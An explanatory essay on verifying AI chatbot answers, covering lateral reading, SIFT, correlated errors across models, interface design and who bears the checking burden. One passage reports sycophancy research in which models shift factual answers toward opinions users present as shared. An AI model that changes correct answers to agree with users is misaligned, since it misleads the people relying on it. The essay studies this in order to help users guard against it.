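People tend to say they care more about a chatbot's uncertainty when the stakes are higher. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of AI users said it was important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health, compared with 59% for everyday information. But only 38.9% gave high stakes as a reason for double-checking answers, while 58.5% said they wanted to be accurate for their own sake and 52.2% said they wanted to be accurate before passing the information on.

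### Checks that add information

A check is most useful when it brings in evidence that the first answer didn't use. Opening the cited page often does this, because the model may have seen only a snippet. In the study by Walters and colleagues, the cited page contradicted the model's answer in 27 of 33 citations when the answer was outdated, compared with only 6 of 694 when it was current. A reader who opened the page would have had a good chance of catching the outdated answer. The error would have been harder to catch in the PayPal case, where the link led to an outdated article and the reader would have had to notice its age.

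Giving a chatbot the right page works much better than asking it for its sources. Google's Gemma 4 31B accepted an outdated claim about a player's club in 14 of 50 cases when it had to find the page in search results, and in 13 of 50 when the researchers also asked for sources. When they put the player's Wikipedia page into the prompt, it made no errors. One of OpenAI's open models improved almost as much, but a small Qwen model still failed in 8 of 49 cases. Someone with a long official document can therefore paste it into the chat and ask about it, though they should still read the relevant passage.

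Following the links back to the primary source is often worthwhile. Caulfield's *SIFT for AI* describes a class exercise about a study that supposedly showed chocolate improves memory. The AI tool linked to a news site, which linked to the journal article. The article's highlights mentioned flavanols, which are compounds found in cocoa, but did not mention chocolate.

Readers can check an unfamiliar source by *lateral reading*, which means leaving the page to find out what others say about it. The source's own "About" page may be of little help. Mah applies this method to chatbots' answers in a Stanford lesson plan, *How do I fact-check AI search results?*, and credits it to research by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew. Caulfield's simplest version is to search for the site's address followed by the word "Wikipedia". For Ulvexa, the invented supplement, a parent would search for the company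 that sells it and find that nobody independent has written about it.

Caulfield built lateral reading into SIFT, a method he introduced in 2017 and put into its present form by 2019. SIFT stands for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. If an AI summary quotes a speech, a user might pause before sharing the quotation, look up the site that published it, search for a report from a better outlet, and find the full speech.

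SIFT begins with a source, but a chatbot's answer blends several. Caulfield's newer proposal, discussed in *What does "Investigate the evidence" mean in the SIFT for AI proposal*, is to follow the first answer with a question such as "What is the evidence for and against this?" He reports that in more than a thousand tests, almost any neutral follow-up improved the answers, and questions about evidence helped most. He did the work with Google, on teaching materials for its AI Mode, and used an automatic grader he built himself. The finding is plausible but needs an independent test.

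Walters and colleagues found some evidence that repeating the question helps models check facts. In 157 checks, models had failed to find the outdated line in a list of facts. Repeating the full question after each page they opened corrected 41 of these. The figure covers only failed checks, so it doesn't show whether repetition would also make some correct answers wrong.

An objection, unlike a neutral follow-up, can make a model abandon a correct answer. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) compared 21 ways of stating an opinion alongside a factual question. Presenting the opinion as shared with the model, as in "we think", swayed answers towards it most, and attributing it to another AI swayed them least. It is safest to leave the opinion out and ask "When can someone born on 25 December 1960 draw a state pension?" rather than "I can draw my pension at 66, right?"

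### Do these habits work in trials?

Teaching people to check has had mixed results. In *Can You Tell Me?*, Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 261 people each researched one medical question, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group had an ordinary search page. A second also saw an AI overview that the researchers had set up to give the wrong answer. A third saw the same overview and could talk to a chatbot that coached them in lateral reading and SIFT but would not answer the question.

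| Group | Correct answers | Opened at least one search result |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Links and wrong overview | 43.2% | 64.2% |
| Links, wrong overview and coach | 52.2% | 42.4% |

The trial doesn't establish that the coach helped. The coached group did nine points better than the group with the overview alone, but a difference that small could be chance. The researchers say the coached group matched the group with links only, because the difference wasn't statistically significant, but the coached group did 14 points worse.

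People talked to the coach for about three minutes on average, and most then opened no search results, perhaps because the coach had used up the time they were willing to spend. Across all groups, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who didn't, though more careful people may have been more likely to open one.

People also favoured pages that answered yes. Of the first results they opened whose snippets gave a clear yes or no, 96.9% gave a yes, although two of the three treatments in the trial don't work. Someone checking whether a treatment works should therefore also search for evidence that it doesn't.

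General warnings may help even less. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave some high school students a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved maths puzzles with its advice, half of which was wrong. They followed wrong advice 52.1% of the time. The text did not significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the correct advice.

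More specific teaching has worked better. *Althea* (2026) cites research in which explicit lessons in lateral reading improved people's use of the method and their accuracy, although they still relied on weak signs of credibility. If a chatbot does the checking, the benefit may not last. MIT News reports that 67 people in a four-week study were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news with a chatbot's help. According to MIT Media Lab, they did not necessarily get better at detecting it on their own, and some got worse the more they used the chatbot.

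### Asking a second chatbot

Laughlin recommends trying two or three AI tools, which is quick and usually free. How much this helps depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. If two tools are each wrong on 10% of questions, both will be wrong on 1% if their errors are independent (0.1 × 0.1), but on close to 10% if they repeat the same page.

The user can see only whether the tools agree. On yes-or-no questions, tools with independent errors agree 82% of the time, and about 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. If the second tool repeats nine in ten of the first one's errors, they agree 98% of the time, but about 9.2% of those answers are wrong, so asking the second tool gives the user almost no new information.

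Real tools fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies.

In the test on Colombian law, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model was right on 90.5% and the average model on about 75%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so someone who doesn't know which model is best could gain from a vote, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting doesn't help. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of 15 models with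 the same average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time.

Search can make different models' errors more or less alike. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that models using the same search service tended to cite similar kinds of source. But when Walters and colleagues gave other models the questions to which Luna had given outdated answers, those models gave outdated answers only 13% of the time, compared with 5% on questions Luna had passed. This test favoured second opinions, because the researchers had made sure that the search results always included a page with the correct answer.

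In the Which? test, comparing tools would have exposed one mistake but not another. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity all caught the ISA mistake that ChatGPT and Copilot had missed. But every tool suggested that passengers could get compensation for a delayed or cancelled flight only if the airline was at fault. An airline that blames extraordinary circumstances has to prove them, and may still owe money if it could reasonably have got passengers there on time. Asking all the tools would only have made a passenger more confident in the mistake. Users know to look further when two tools disagree, but it is also worth checking whether tools that agree cite the same page.

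### What designers can change

Companies can make answers more accurate (raising *p*), errors easier to notice (raising *d*) and checks quicker (lowering *c*).

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues used their experiment with the fictional chatbot to test two common features, links and explanations. When the chatbot gave a bare answer, people agreed with it 78.2% of the time if it was wrong and 67.2% if it was right. Adding links lowered agreement with wrong answers to 68.2% and raised agreement with right ones to 73.4%. Adding an explanation instead raised both, to 82.8% and 78.2%. Links therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, while explanations mostly made the chatbot more persuasive.

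The links in this experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, which not every product can guarantee. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one, so a design that depends on people following links will leave many of them unprotected.

Readers can spot some errors without following a link, because the answer contradicts itself. One explanation stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, so the difference may partly reflect those particular questions. Still, a product could check its own answers for contradictions and point them out. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims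 to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) presents a design for data analysis that marks a false claim in red and highlights the conflicting evidence beside it.

Showing the relevant passage would also make answers easier to check. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, people preferred excerpts from a source to a bare link for this reason. Showing a confidence score is riskier, because a company that overstates confidence may lose more trust when an answer is wrong. In the same researchers' experiment, trust fell further after a wrong answer labelled high-confidence than after one labelled low-confidence.

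Designers can also remove some errors before the user sees them. They could require a search tool to open a page before it answers a question about who holds a job or which rule applies. The company would need more time and computing power for every such question, but Luna would have had a better chance of learning that PayPal had a new chief executive.

### Does checking destroy the benefit?

If every answer needs checking, the user might as well do the research without a chatbot. In Spatharioti and colleagues' car experiment, people given the AI tool finished each task 1.8 minutes sooner than people given links, so a two-minute check per task would have taken longer than the time saved.

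The objection is correct that checking every answer can take more time than it saves. Suppose someone asks 100 questions at *p* = 0.91, and each mistake would waste ten minutes. Checking all the answers would take 200 minutes and save about 81. But if ten of the questions are about tax or travel, where a mistake would waste five hours, checking only those ten would take 20 minutes and save about four hours on average.

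People can also check only the part of an answer they plan to use, such as one date in a long reply. Caulfield similarly says that people can stop checking a claim after the first steps if they are just curious, but should go further if they plan to share it, if it has real consequences or if it has made them emotional.

The user also has to guess *p* and *L* before checking, and may not know enough to see the warning signs. The person who asked about a £25,000 ISA allowance would have had no reason to think the question was risky. In such cases the stakes are a better guide, since most people know when a question involves a lot of money or their health.

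### Should the burden fall on the companies?

When Which? showed the companies its findings, Google pointed to Gemini's reminders to double-check answers, and Microsoft said it encourages people to verify them. Such a reminder is easy to add, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check if it appears under all of them. Google also said that Gemini recommends professional advice on legal, medical and financial matters, but Laughlin reports that the tools tested did so surprisingly rarely on legal and financial questions.

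There are strong reasons to expect more from the companies, which choose the model and the search system and can measure error rates that users can't see. If a million people asked the same question and each spent two minutes checking the answer, the checking would take about 33,000 hours in total. A company that corrected the answer once would save nearly all of that time.

But a company usually can't know how much a mistake would harm a particular person. One user might ask about the pension age to settle an argument, and another to decide when to retire. A product that treated every question as high-stakes would be slow and would decline to answer too often. It makes sense for companies to be responsible for making answers accurate and easy to check, and for users to decide how much certainty they need. Until companies do their part, however, users suffer the consequences of errors, so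 the woman should still look up her pension age on the government's website.
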